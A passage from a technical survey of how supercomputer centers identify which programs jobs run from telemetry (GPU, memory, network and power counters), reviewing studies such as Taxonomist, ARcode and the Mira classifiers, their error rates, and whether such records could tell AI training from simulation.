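# Application fingerprinting from job telemetry at high-performance computing centers

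## What supercomputer centers record about each job

Application fingerprinting is the practice of identifying which program a computer is running from measurements of its activity, without reading the program itself. At supercomputer centers, these measurements are called telemetry, and they include the processor activity, memory use and power draw that a system records about its own operation. Centers began to collect telemetry to keep expensive machines busy and in good repair. Researchers then used it to train software to recognize individual programs. The same methods are relevant to the newer question of whether a center's records can distinguish AI training from scientific simulation. Even if they can, an outsider might not be able to rely on the records to check the center, because the center produces them.

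A supercomputer is a set of separate computers, called nodes, that share a fast network and common storage. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a large one, Perlmutter, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California. It has 3,072 nodes with only ordinary processors (CPUs) and 1,792 nodes that also have four GPUs each, which are chips that carry out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The operator, the organization that runs the facility and controls its hardware and software, lets many users share the machine. A user writes a short script that names a program, a number of nodes and a time limit, and submits it as a job. Software called the scheduler, which is Slurm at most European centers, holds the job in a queue, assigns nodes to it when they come free, and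 logs who ran what, where and when. The log contains little about what ran, often only a name that the user made up for the job.

For a long time, operators hesitated to measure much beyond this. In *Evaluating and Influencing Extreme-Scale Monitoring Implementations*, Barry, Brandt and colleagues attribute this largely to a fear of slowing users' programs. They report that a decade of readings about once a second has produced no statistically significant slowdown.

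Centers began monitoring jobs mainly to improve efficiency. *Comprehensive Resource Use Monitoring for HPC Systems with TACC Stats*, by Evans, Barth and colleagues (2014), describes a monitor that the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) ran on every node for every job, because users seldom tune their programs and nobody knew which jobs were wasting computing time. The tool is now called *HPCPerf Stats*, and its nightly analysis flags jobs that leave nodes idle, use the wrong network or suddenly lose speed. A sudden loss of speed can point to failing hardware. Job records also help centers plan new systems. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues use GPU records at Indiana University to help decide what the next system should contain.

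Centers also look for jobs that hurt other users. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (Suarez, Bockelmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of eight German centers, mentions dashboards that flag jobs for opening and closing files on the shared file system at a harmful rate. It lists identifying the program behind a job as another use, but in 2024 none of the eight centers ran machine learning in production to classify jobs. Fingerprinting is therefore mostly a secondary use of data that centers gather for other purposes, which explains much about the gaps in that data.

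### Two kinds of periodic work

A scientific simulation starts from a state, such as the pressure, temperature and wind in every cell of a grid covering the Earth, and computes the state a short moment later. Each processor holds one part of the grid and uses neighboring cells to update its own. Cells at the edge of a part have neighbors on other processors, so the processors swap boundary values in a halo exchange. Then the next time step begins. A molecular simulation works similarly. It computes the forces among the atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. A run may take millions of steps, pausing occasionally to write the state to storage.

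AI training is a loop too. A model consists largely of a very large set of numbers called weights. In each training step, the GPUs run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), compute how each weight contributed to the error in the output (the backward pass), and adjust the weights slightly. When many GPUs work on different examples, they have to combine their corrections before adjusting the weights, commonly with an all-reduce, which combines numbers from all processors and gives every processor the result. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times, using the next batch each time, and saves a copy of the weights at intervals.

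Both kinds of program can therefore keep GPUs busy for hours, alternate regularly between computing and communicating, and occasionally write large files. Because a record of busy GPUs under a regular load fits either one, telling them apart requires finer detail, such as the type of arithmetic or the pattern of traffic between processors.

### The data sources

Most readings come from a small program that runs in the background on each node. In the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS), samplers on the nodes read counters, and other computers pull the values over the network and store them. Agelastos, Allan and colleagues built LDMS because the usual system monitors were too coarse to show how applications use a machine (*The Lightweight Distributed Metric Service*, 2014). *LDMS New Features for Deployment in Advanced Environments and Feedback for Operations* (Brandt, 2025) lists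 samplers for processors, GPUs, memory, network and file systems, and puts identifying "application execution behaviors" first among typical uses. The scale of collection varies widely between sites. Among the German centers, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre handles up to 8 million metrics, some ten times a second, while the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology handles 115,000 every 30 seconds.

Performance counters, the oldest of the detailed data sources, are registers in a chip that count events such as instructions executed or bytes moved. From CPU counters, a center can compute how many clock cycles a program needs per instruction and how heavily it uses memory bandwidth. Evans and colleagues describe a seven-node job in which one node averaged about 0.5 cycles per instruction and the other six about 2.7. They infer that only one node was doing any work. But the totals don't include the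 program's name or show which line of code caused the events.

Memory readings show how much memory is in use on each node, but not what it holds. Network interfaces count the bytes and packets that pass through them, along with errors. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was still being deployed when Barry and colleagues wrote. Each of its interfaces offered potentially hundreds of counters, and the laboratory's sampler kept about forty by default. These counters give totals for each interface, not the recipient or purpose of any message.

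A separate tool, Darshan, records file access by intercepting a program's calls to the file system. It writes one log each time the program runs, summarizing how the program read and wrote its files. In a seminar for NERSC users, Argonne National Laboratory (2021) explained that the log's file name begins with the user name, program name and job number, so each log can be matched directly to its job. Darshan's main weakness is coverage. It traditionally handled only programs built on MPI, the standard library that the processes of a parallel program use to exchange messages, and much AI software doesn't use MPI. Version 3.2.0 added support for programs without MPI, and version 3.5.0 fixed a fault in how Darshan captured file access by programs that use NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work.

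For GPUs, the simplest source is NVML, the management library that NVIDIA supplies with its chips. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU "utilization" as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel (a function that executes on the GPU) was running, measured over a period of between a sixth of a second and one second. The figure doesn't measure how much of the chip is in use, so a kernel that occupies a small part of the chip counts as much as one that fills it.

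NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) goes further. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, it gives separate readings for:

- the share of time in which the GPU's multiprocessors hold work, including work that is waiting for memory
- activity of the tensor cores, units built for matrix multiplication
- activity of the units for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit numbers (FP64, FP32 and FP16)
- traffic to the GPU's own memory, to other GPUs over NVLink, and to the rest of the node over PCIe

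The number formats are the most promising entries on this list for telling simulation from AI training. Suarez and colleagues point out that AI training tolerates low-precision arithmetic and that it is unclear how many traditional simulation codes can use it too. Recent GPUs provide more detail, and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists tensor-core activity by format, from 8-bit to 64-bit.

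DCGM readings are ambiguous, since a tensor activity of 20% can mean either that a fifth of the chip was fully busy the whole time or that the whole chip was busy for a fifth of the time. The readings also do not identify the code that ran. Collecting them depends on the operator's cooperation, because it requires administrator rights and anyone who controls the service can pause it, which leaves the profiling fields blank.

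Until recently a center had to install DCGM to get this detail. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVML itself offers similar readings on GPUs from the Hopper generation onward. The team collected them once a minute for four weeks on 52 nodes with four H100 GPUs each at RWTH Aachen University. They found that several of the readings can be misleading because they count clock cycles, and the GPU changes its clock speed while it works. In test programs, the raw figure for multiprocessor activity differed from the figure in NVIDIA's detailed profiler by 28 percentage points on average, and by about 2 points after a correction for clock speed. A classifier trained on uncorrected figures could partly learn clock settings.

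Power readings can come from inside or outside the node. A GPU keeps a running total of the energy it has used, from which software computes average power. Power distribution units provide separate readings, which a management computer collects over the network without involving the node. Suarez and colleagues caution that many of these external interfaces respond slowly and that it may be uncertain exactly when a measurement was taken. A power reading also covers everything the device is doing, so quite different mixes of work can produce the same value.

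XALT comes closest to identifying the program directly. According to TACC's *XALT*, it is meant to give support staff job-level information about the programs and libraries people use. XALT hooks into the linker, the tool that assembles a program from its parts, and runs its own code before and after the program. It can also track packages that users load in R, MATLAB or Python. Each site filters what it keeps, since a record of every program would overwhelm the collection. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) in Illinois documents two gaps. For an MPI job, XALT records only the first process, and a run that ends abnormally leaves no end record. Program names are also weak evidence, because users can rename files and AI programs often appear simply as Python, as did about 99% of the AI program runs that Weakley and colleagues identified. Still, a classifier needs examples of jobs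 whose program is already known, and records like these are an obvious source.

### From node readings to job records

A reading from a node does not always include a job number. On Perlmutter, each GPU sample has a time, a node, a GPU and a value, while the Slurm log has each job's start time, end time and list of nodes but no counter values. Cankur and colleagues match samples to jobs by node and time. If job 501 held nodes 12 and 13 from 14:00 to 15:30, a sample from node 12 at 14:20 belongs to job 501. They discard samples that match no job, and jobs shorter than three minutes because these have too few samples. The method is reliable on Perlmutter's GPU nodes because a job there always receives whole nodes. Clock differences do little harm because LDMS sample times vary by only a few milliseconds across large machines, according to Barry and colleagues.

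Readings are harder to attribute to a job when jobs share a node. At Indiana University, when two jobs with one GPU each ran on the same node, each job's record at first included both GPUs. Staff fixed this by restricting each record to the GPUs visible to that job. Some centers avoid having to match readings to jobs afterward by attaching the job number when they collect the data. TACC Stats took a reading when a job started, every ten minutes while it ran and when it ended, and labeled each reading with the job number. Livermore planned to have scripts that run before and after each job on El Capitan supply the number to LDMS.

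The larger loss comes from the sampling interval. DCGM takes a reading every second by default and can take one every tenth of a second, but Perlmutter's administrators set the interval to ten seconds, and Livermore chose five for most El Capitan samplers as a first compromise to limit the volume of data. An instantaneous reading, such as the amount of GPU memory in use, misses whatever rises and falls between two samples. An average over the interval includes every burst but flattens it. For example, one gigabyte sent in one second reads as one gigabyte per second whether it flowed evenly or in bursts. Wassermann and colleagues say that the newer NVML readings miss no load spikes, because the chip adds up its counters continuously, but this preserves only the total and not the shape of the spike.

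Infrequent sampling obscures a job's rhythm more than its other features. Recovering a cycle from regular samples requires more than two samples per cycle, so sampling every ten seconds captures only cycles longer than 20 seconds, and sampling every second captures only those longer than two seconds. If a training step takes half a second, each ten-second average covers twenty whole steps, so the averages are almost identical and the record looks flat. Instantaneous readings can also show a false rhythm. If a load repeats every 0.9 seconds and the monitor samples it once a second, the samples trace a wave nine seconds long. At these intervals, the record still shows the general level of each reading, the balance between readings, and slow events such as start-up or a long pause to save files.

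### Measuring a classifier's errors

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign new cases to classes. In the simplest design, researchers reduce each job to a row of numbers, such as the average and maximum of every reading, and label it with the name of the program. An algorithm then finds combinations of numbers that separate the labels. To check whether the classifier works on new jobs, researchers score it only on labeled jobs they set aside before training, which is called a held-out test. The choice of jobs matters because the test is easy if they are near-copies of the training examples.

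The following counts are invented. Suppose a classifier has to flag AI training among 1,000 held-out jobs.

| | Flagged as AI training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training jobs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other jobs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 90 of 135, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are true cases, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

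Accuracy and the F1 score are also common summary figures. Accuracy is the share of all jobs that the classifier gets right. In the example it is 94.5%, only 4.5 percentage points above the 90% that a classifier would reach by never flagging anything. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.77 in the example. With many programs to tell apart, researchers often compute F1 for each program and average the results.

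Recall and the false-positive rate each describe one row of the table, so they stay the same if the mix of jobs changes and the jobs within each row remain alike. Precision does not:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 1% of 10,000 jobs were AI training, the same classifier would flag 90 of the 100 training jobs, but it would also flag 495 other jobs. Its precision would fall from 67% to 15%.

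## Controlled experiments: recognizing known programs from node data

Researchers can most easily get reliably labeled jobs by running the programs themselves. Ates, Tuncer and colleagues did this in *Taxonomist* (2018) on Volta, a 52-node machine at Sandia National Laboratories with two 12-core CPUs in each node. They wanted a method that didn't need names or program files, because names are weak evidence and program files differ greatly when users compile the same source code with different settings. Earlier researchers had followed a program's MPI calls, but this means linking a monitoring tool into the program, which can slow it by up to 5%. On Volta, LDMS was already collecting 721 memory, processor and network metrics from every node every second.

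### How Taxonomist works

Taxonomist treats each node of a job separately, so a job on four nodes yields four examples. It first cuts 40 seconds from each end of the record, because start-up and shutdown differ from the main work. It drops metrics that never change and converts running totals into increases, so readings of 500, 620 and 760 become 120 and 140.

This leaves one series of readings per metric, whose length depends on how long the job ran. Taxonomist reduces each series to 11 statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, five percentiles, skew (how lopsided the readings are) and kurtosis (how prone they are to extreme values). With 721 metrics, that gives at most 7,931 numbers per node, however long the job ran. These statistics don't preserve the order of the readings. For example, a metric that alternates between 0 and 100 every second gives the same 11 statistics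 as one that stays at 0 for the first half of the record and at 100 for the second.

Taxonomist then trains one classifier for each program to separate it from all the others. Random forests worked best of the algorithms the team tried. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the numbers, and its confidence in an answer is the share of trees that agree on it. Taxonomist labels the node with the program whose classifier has the highest confidence, or "unknown" if no classifier reaches 0.75. Because each program has its own classifier, a center can add a program without retraining all the other classifiers.

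### Scores on the eleven programs

The team trained Taxonomist on 11 programs. Six came from the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a suite of small codes that each exercise one numerical method. Most of the other five were cut-down versions of scientific codes, such as those for molecular dynamics. Each program ran repeatedly on four nodes with three inputs, and four of the programs also ran on 32 nodes with a fourth input.

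In the easiest test, the researchers divided all the runs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Random forests reached an F-score of 1.000, and an older method that used only power readings reached 0.931. Ates and colleagues call this test unrealistic because the training data contained every program with every input, so each test run repeated a combination that the classifier had already learned from.

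The team then removed one input from the training data and left the test data unchanged. Taxonomist still recognized runs with that input at confidence thresholds up to 0.9, but labeled them unknown above that. In another test, the team removed a whole program from training and counted "unknown" as the right answer for it. This mostly worked too, except with BT and SP, two partial differential equation solvers that behave alike. When one was missing from training, Taxonomist tended to mistake it for the other. The paper reports overall F-scores above 95%, which is slightly optimistic because the threshold of 0.75 was the one that gave the best average score in these same tests.

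The most useful metric was a memory statistic for six of the 11 programs, a network counter for three and a measure of processor time for two. For BT, it was the number of file pages held in memory. Linux can keep these pages after a program ends, so unless the system clears them between jobs, the count partly reflects what ran on the node before.

### A lookup table instead of a classifier

Recognizing a program may require far fewer than thousands of numbers per node. In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) tried to recognize the same 11 programs from one metric and two minutes of data. They took the idea from Shazam, which identifies a song by looking up a short recording in a table of audio fingerprints.

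Each entry in their dictionary maps a key to the programs and inputs that produced it in training. The key combines a metric's name, the node's position in the job, a time window, and the metric's rounded average over that window. The window runs from 60 to 120 seconds after the start, late enough to miss most of the start-up phase. The main results use a Linux count of mapped memory pages, which include the program's own code and the libraries it uses.

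Rounding is necessary because two runs of the same program almost never give exactly the same average. The "rounding depth" is the number of leading digits kept after rounding. For example, 1,358 becomes 1,360 at depth 3, 1,400 at depth 2, and 1,000 at depth 1.

Take two programs, A and B, each with one training run on four nodes, and a new run of A that the dictionary should recognize. These averages are invented:

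| | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, training run | 6,032 | 5,981 | 6,013 | 6,024 |
| Program B, training run | 6,238 | 6,214 | 6,187 | 6,229 |
| New run | 6,041 | 5,968 | 6,022 | 6,063 |

At depth 2, A's entries are 6,000 on every node and B's are 6,200. The new run rounds to 6,000 on nodes 0, 1 and 2 and to 6,100 on node 3. Three nodes match A and node 3 matches nothing, so the lookup returns A.

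At depth 1 every number in the table becomes 6,000. The new run matches A and B equally well on all four nodes, which is a collision, and the lookup returns both names. At depth 3 the new run's keys are 6,040, 5,970, 6,020 and 6,060, while A's are 6,030, 5,980, 6,010 and 6,020. None of the new keys matches A's key for the same node, so the lookup treats the run as unknown even though its program is in the dictionary. Jakobsche and colleagues choose the depth by cross-validation within the training data.

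Both problems occur in the real data. In the team's printed example dictionary, which uses depth 2, BT and SP have identical keys on all four nodes, and depth 3 separates them. FT, a program that computes Fourier transforms, gives 6,000 with all three of its inputs, so the dictionary would probably recognize it with a fourth. But miniAMR, which refines a grid where more detail is needed, gives 7,800 with one input, 8,000 with another, and either 10,000 or 11,000 with the third. A miniAMR run with a new input could easily match nothing, or match another program. The third input gives two values partly because of the rounding, since at depth 2 the gap between neighboring keys jumps from 100 to 1,000 once the average passes 10,000.

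The dictionary reached F-scores above 0.95 on repeated runs. Four memory metrics each scored 1.0 on their own, and network counters scored about 0.95. These results are only loosely comparable with Taxonomist's, because the public data that Jakobsche and colleagues used contain only a third of the original runs and 562 of the 721 metrics. Their table lists 30 repeats of each program and input on four nodes and six on 32 nodes, a total of 1,014 runs, but it is unclear whether these are the original runs or the public third.

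For a one-hour job on four nodes, Taxonomist starts from about ten million readings, while the dictionary starts from 240. Taxonomist, as built, labels a job only after it ends, although Ates and colleagues say it could be adapted to use only the first few minutes of data. The dictionary gives an answer two minutes into the run, and a person can check it by reading the matching entries. The dictionary also combines all of a job's nodes into one result, whereas Taxonomist labels each node separately.

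The design of the test probably contributed as much as the method to success with so little data. With only 11 programs and up to 30 repeats of the same input, one stable number can separate nearly all of them. The mapped-page count may be stable because it depends heavily on a program's code and libraries, and the Sandia team compiled all 11 programs with the same family of compilers. Neither study tested a recompiled version of a known program, even though recompilation was one reason for avoiding program files.

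### Rejecting unknown applications

Users constantly bring new programs to a supercomputer, and a classifier that must choose from the names it was trained on will mislabel them all. To avoid this, Taxonomist rejects a run when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the dictionary rejects a run when no key matches. A higher threshold or finer rounding rejects more unknown programs, but also more runs of known programs whose input or behavior is slightly unusual.

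The dictionary can also run out of unused keys. At depth 2 there are only 90 possible values between 1,000 and 9,900, and the nodes of one job often have similar averages, so using several nodes adds less than it might seem to. With 11 programs, most keys stay unused, and an unknown program will often produce a key that isn't in the dictionary. If there were hundreds of programs, most keys in the common range would be taken, and an unknown program would usually match one. Jakobsche and colleagues say it is unclear whether fingerprints can remain exclusive for larger sets of programs, and they suggest combining several metrics or time windows in one key.

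F-scores can also make a method seem better at rejecting unknown programs than it is. When Ates and colleagues removed one program from training, they still tested on all 11. Suppose all 11 are equally common, and a classifier names the ten known programs perfectly but always gives the eleventh the same wrong name. Its F-score, averaged over the classes, is still about 0.89, even though it never recognizes an unknown program. A score of 0.95 is therefore a much smaller improvement than it would be over a baseline of zero.

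Jakobsche and colleagues therefore added harder tests. In one, the test data contained only a program left out of training, and in another, only an input left out of training. They acknowledge that both results leave room for improvement. The 95% figure is for recognizing repeated runs and shouldn't be assumed for an entirely new program or input.

The Taxonomist team also tested its classifier on 58,366 jobs that 28 Volta users had run between August 2016 and January 2017, and on a set of cryptocurrency miners and password crackers. It counted "unknown" as the correct answer for every job. The F-scores were almost perfect, which is good evidence that Taxonomist rarely mistakes ordinary work for one of its 11 benchmarks. But a classifier that labeled everything "unknown" would have scored perfectly, so the result has to be read together with the scores for known programs. The user jobs also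 had no labels, so the team assumed that none of them was a run of the 11 benchmarks.

### ARcode: real jobs as images

Researchers who choose their own programs and inputs get clean labels but little variety. *ARcode* (Li, Cook and Chen, 2023) used the same kind of node data but replaced the benchmarks with jobs that users had run on Cori, a supercomputer at NERSC. Its dataset has 23,665 jobs from 12 scientific programs, including VASP for quantum-mechanical simulation of materials, Gromacs for proteins and WRF for weather. The jobs used 1 to 2,048 nodes and lasted from one minute to 48 hours.

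The center derived a program name for each job from the user's script, but about 42.4% of these names were wrong, many as uninformative as "test" or "b.sh". Li and colleagues kept only jobs with accurate names, so the labels are trustworthy, but the jobs may come disproportionately from users who label their work carefully.

ARcode uses three readings that most centers can collect: node power, instructions per clock cycle and memory in use. It averages each reading over all the nodes of a job and stretches or compresses the series to 128 points. Each point covers about five seconds of a ten-minute job but 22.5 minutes of a 48-hour job, so the longer job's series loses any repeating patterns shorter than that.

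Each series then becomes a square image. ARcode first rescales the readings so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1:

x′ = (2x − max − min) / (max − min)

The brightness of the point in row i and column j depends on the readings at times i and j:

G(i, j) = cos(arccos x′ᵢ + arccos x′ⱼ)

Two moments give 1 if both are at the maximum or both are at the minimum, and −1 if one is at the maximum and the other at the minimum. The image therefore shows how every moment in the run relates to every other. ARcode stacks the three images like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph and passes them to a convolutional neural network. The network learns local patterns in images, so nobody has to choose summary statistics by hand.

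With no confidence threshold, ARcode identified 89.67% of jobs correctly. A random forest that used Taxonomist's 11 statistics on the same three readings did better, at 93.81%. One likely reason is that ARcode rescales the readings, so a job that grows from 10 to 20 gigabytes of memory can produce the same image as one that grows from 40 to 80, even though their minimum, mean and maximum differ.

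ARcode did better than the random forest once the confidence threshold passed 0.4. At 0.8, its accuracy on BerkeleyGW, a materials code, was 83.94%, against 62.06% for the forest. This comparison favors ARcode somewhat, because confidence means different things in the two methods. A forest's confidence is the share of its trees that agree, while a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. In the test with a program missing from training, the forest did better below a threshold of 0.8 and ARcode did better above it. That test also included the other 11 programs.

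Li and colleagues also tried to recognize jobs before they finished. From the first quarter of a run, ARcode correctly named 77.27% of WRF jobs but only 12.88% of jobs that ran Espresso, a program for electronic structure. Random guessing among 12 programs would be right about 8% of the time. For the chemistry program NWChem, ARcode named 46.73% of jobs correctly from three quarters of the run and 89.79% from the full run. The dictionary, by contrast, succeeded after two minutes. The two results don't contradict each other, because the methods and metrics differ, but real users vary their inputs and run lengths far more than the Volta experiments did, which makes the beginning of a job a weaker clue to the rest.

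Taxonomist scored 1.000, while a similar method scored 93.81% on Cori. The drop has at least two possible causes, the greater variety of real jobs and the use of three metrics instead of 721, and nobody has separated their effects. The 93.81% figure may be somewhat high. The Cori paper doesn't describe keeping all of a user's jobs in either the training data or the test data, so the training data could have included near-copies of test jobs.

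### No deep learning job in the test sets

None of the labeled programs in these three studies was a deep learning job. Taxonomist's 11 are all numerical benchmarks or small simulation codes, and its extra test programs were cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker. The dictionary study used the same data. ARcode's 12 programs are all scientific, although Li and colleagues note in their introduction that AI was becoming a critical part of supercomputer workloads. Some of Volta's 58,366 user jobs could have been AI training, but without labels there is no way to tell. Both machines ran the jobs on CPUs, so the data contain none of the GPU readings, such as number formats, that might distinguish AI training from other work.

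The classifiers are also designed to match a job to a particular program in their training data, which is a narrower task than detecting AI training. Taxonomist should label an AI training run "unknown", as it would a new climate model. To flag AI training in general, a classifier would have to learn what many AI training programs have in common, including programs absent from its examples. The results from Volta and Cori don't show whether that is possible.

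Each study also trained and tested on a single machine. Li and colleagues used only one type of processor within Cori, because readings of the same program with the same input can differ considerably between processor types. Ates and colleagues cite earlier work in which even power readings from different servers were not consistently comparable. A center that buys a new system will therefore probably need to collect new training examples.

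The Basel researchers who developed the dictionary have since shifted their focus from resource use to program files. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) adapts a method for measuring how similar two files are. *SIREN* (2025) describes a tool that gathers information about running processes and their program files, partly because recognition from resource use can fail when a system is noisy or a program is a new variant.

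Experiments on GPUs have extended this work to AI programs. At the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference, Jiri Gogela of the security company Trend Micro presented an "execution fingerprint" built from the frequency and timing of calls, and tried it on machine learning training, inference (running a finished model) and cryptocurrency mining. In the abstract, he reports high accuracy but gives no error rate.

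Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, ran AI and simulation programs side by side on the same GPUs. To predict how a new program will respond when a center limits the GPU's clock speed, Minos finds programs that behave alike but doesn't identify them. It reads the power of an AMD MI300X GPU every one or two milliseconds, far more often than most centers do. It keeps the readings that are at least half of the chip's rated power, sorts them into bins by size, and calculates the share in each bin. It then groups programs with similar shares.

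The groups mixed AI and simulation programs. When trained on one dataset, the image classifier ResNet-50 fell into the same high-power group as LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics code, though the two were the farthest apart within that group. Jain and colleagues then tested Minos on a new program, the language model Qwen1.5-MoE running inference. Its closest match in power was MILC, a particle physics code, at a distance of 0.01 on a scale where 0 means identical proportions. They used MILC's behavior to choose a clock limit for the language model, and its power peaks exceeded the target by only about 5%.

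A program's group could also change with its input. MILC was in the low-power group on a small grid and in the mixed group on a larger one, and ResNet-50 changed groups with the dataset. Two implementations of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network, had similar power profiles on the same data, but one was limited mainly by computation and the other by memory.

Because of these overlaps, inferring AI training from power levels alone is risky, even with very frequent readings, though other methods might still recognize it. Minos, like Taxonomist, discards the order of the readings, so it loses the regular rhythm of training steps. Its power groups also don't take into account number formats or traffic between GPUs, and Jain and colleagues did not train a model to separate AI from simulation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a classifier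 built to detect training. It uses nine GPU readings taken once a second, and its features include measures of rhythm.

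## Recognizing users' real jobs from production records

ARcode is one of several studies that use jobs from a working supercomputer instead of controlled runs. The main weakness of such studies is their labels, because somebody has to work out afterward which application each job ran, usually from the name of the program file. Labeling errors affect both the training and the testing of the classifier.

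### Known and unknown programs on Stampede

In *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2015), Gallo, White and colleagues tried to identify the programs behind jobs on Stampede, a supercomputer at TACC. Their group at the University at Buffalo develops XDMoD, a tool for managing supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its SUPReMM component adds performance data for each job. The performance data came from TACC Stats and the program names from Lariat, the predecessor of XALT.

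The team took every Stampede job of 2014 that ran for more than a minute, 1,683,850 jobs, and compared the path of each program file with a list of 121 widely used programs. This labeled 969,641 jobs, or 58%. Another 14% had a file name that matched nothing on the list, such as "main" or "a.out", the default name compilers give a program. The remaining 28% had no recorded name, mostly because the user hadn't started the program with TACC's own launch command.

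Each row of data contained one job's averages over its whole duration and all its nodes, plus some measures of how much the nodes differed. Gallo and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundaries that leave the widest gap between classes, on 100,000 labeled jobs. It correctly identified the program in 97% of another 100,000 jobs, which came from 20 programs. Five features were enough for 90% accuracy: memory in use, its variation between nodes, clock cycles per instruction, clock cycles per cache load, and the share of processor time spent in the operating system.

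Many of the classifier's errors were jobs mislabeled as VASP, the most common program. VASP accounted for a third of the jobs and was the most frequent wrong answer for 17 of the other 19 programs. The classifier also had trouble separating similar programs, and it most often mistook GROMACS for LAMMPS, another molecular dynamics code.

The team then applied the classifier to the jobs without labels. At a confidence threshold of about 80%, it could identify at most a fifth of them, whereas more than 85% of the labeled test jobs passed a stricter threshold of 90%. Gallo and colleagues concluded that the unlabeled jobs were mostly users' own programs, and that the list of 121 names had missed few runs of well-known programs.

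They also merged the programs into 12 broad groups, such as molecular dynamics and fluid dynamics, and trained a classifier to recognize the group, a task closer to detecting AI training. It again scored 97% on known programs but could again place only about a fifth of the unlabeled jobs. Nobody knows what those jobs were, so some may have belonged to none of the groups. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a classifier trained on some programs of a type to recognize other programs of that type.

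Python had the lowest score of the 12 groups, at 66%. Gallo and colleagues attribute the weak results to small numbers of jobs, but that can't fully explain Python's score, since Python had 2,041 jobs and lattice QCD, a method in particle physics, scored 89% with 344. A more likely reason is that the "Python" label covers whatever users wrote in that language. None of the other 19 labels in the test of individual programs names an AI framework, so any AI work in the labeled data was probably in this group.

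### Argonne's records from Mira

The highest scores on production data come from Mira, a supercomputer that Argonne retired at the end of 2019. Liu, Lewis and colleagues combined records of computing, communication and file access in *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility* (2020). A job on Mira could start many programs, one after another or at the same time, so they classified each program run separately.

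They described a run with seven numbers:

- the share of its time spent on communication between processes
- the share spent on file access through MPI
- operations per second
- floating-point operations per second
- processes per node
- memory reads per clock cycle
- memory writes per clock cycle

The data were 127,585 runs from 2018. The 20 most common file names covered 94.9% of them, and everything else got the label "other". The team used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. After training on a random 70% of the runs, the model labeled 99.5% of the rest correctly.

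Later that year, Lewis, Liu and colleagues, in *Log-Based Identification, Classification, and Behavior Prediction of HPC Applications*, repeated the test on the same runs with 12 hardware counters and no records of MPI calls or file access. The counters covered events such as cache misses, instructions and network packets, and the team divided each count by the run time. Accuracy was 99.1%, precision 96.7% and recall 96.3%. If precision and recall are averages over the 21 labels, the gap between them and the accuracy suggests that the classifier did worse on the rarer programs.

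These figures are better evidence of how the classifier handles repeated work than new work. Mira's workload was very repetitive, and the 30 most active users used about 65% of the machine time. Because the split was random, runs from the same user, and even from the same job, could be in both the training and test data. When Liu and colleagues plotted the runs with similar ones close together, the clusters matched file names fairly well, but they also matched user names. The classifier may therefore have learned some users' habits as well as the behavior of programs. Users choose one of the seven features, the number of processes per node. Testing on users absent from the training data would have shown how much users' habits mattered.

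The runs were also a selected group, because the counter readings came from Autoperf, a monitoring library that covered only about 22% of Mira's program runs between 2016 and 2019. Autoperf left no record if a program didn't use MPI, failed to shut MPI down properly, or came from an unsupported compiler. Users could also switch it off, and Liu and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some of the heaviest users did so because they worried about speed. Lewis and colleagues point out that other tools can read the same counters, but their own data also came from Autoperf, so their test has the same gap.

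Both Argonne papers suggest using such classifiers to check that projects run the work they received computing time for. For that purpose, the missing 78% is a bigger problem than the 0.5% error rate, because a user with something to hide could have turned off the monitoring.

### What a file name is worth

The 99.5% accuracy on Mira measures how often the classifier predicted the correct file name, which does not always identify the program. Different programs get the same label if their users both name them "main", and a single program gets several labels if its user renames each version. In either case, a classifier that correctly identifies the program can be marked wrong.

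In the Stampede study, Gallo and colleagues also tried to predict which jobs had failed. They used the exit code, a number that a job returns when it ends, as the label. The classifiers fitted the training data very well but did poorly on new jobs. The exit code was a bad label because it usually belongs to the last command in the user's script, so a simulation that finished normally can count as a failure if a later command to delete a file didn't work. The readings might have been adequate for detecting failed simulations, but the researchers couldn't test this with that label.

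AI jobs that run in Python are hard to recognize from the program file, because that file is the Python interpreter, which is the same whether the user's script trains a neural network, sorts a table or controls a simulation.

### Comparing program files by fuzzy hashing

One remedy is to identify a program by the contents of its file instead of its name. A hash is a short string of characters computed from those contents. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single bit of the file changes the whole string, so the hash can identify only exact copies. This is a serious limit at a supercomputer center, where users constantly edit and recompile their programs.

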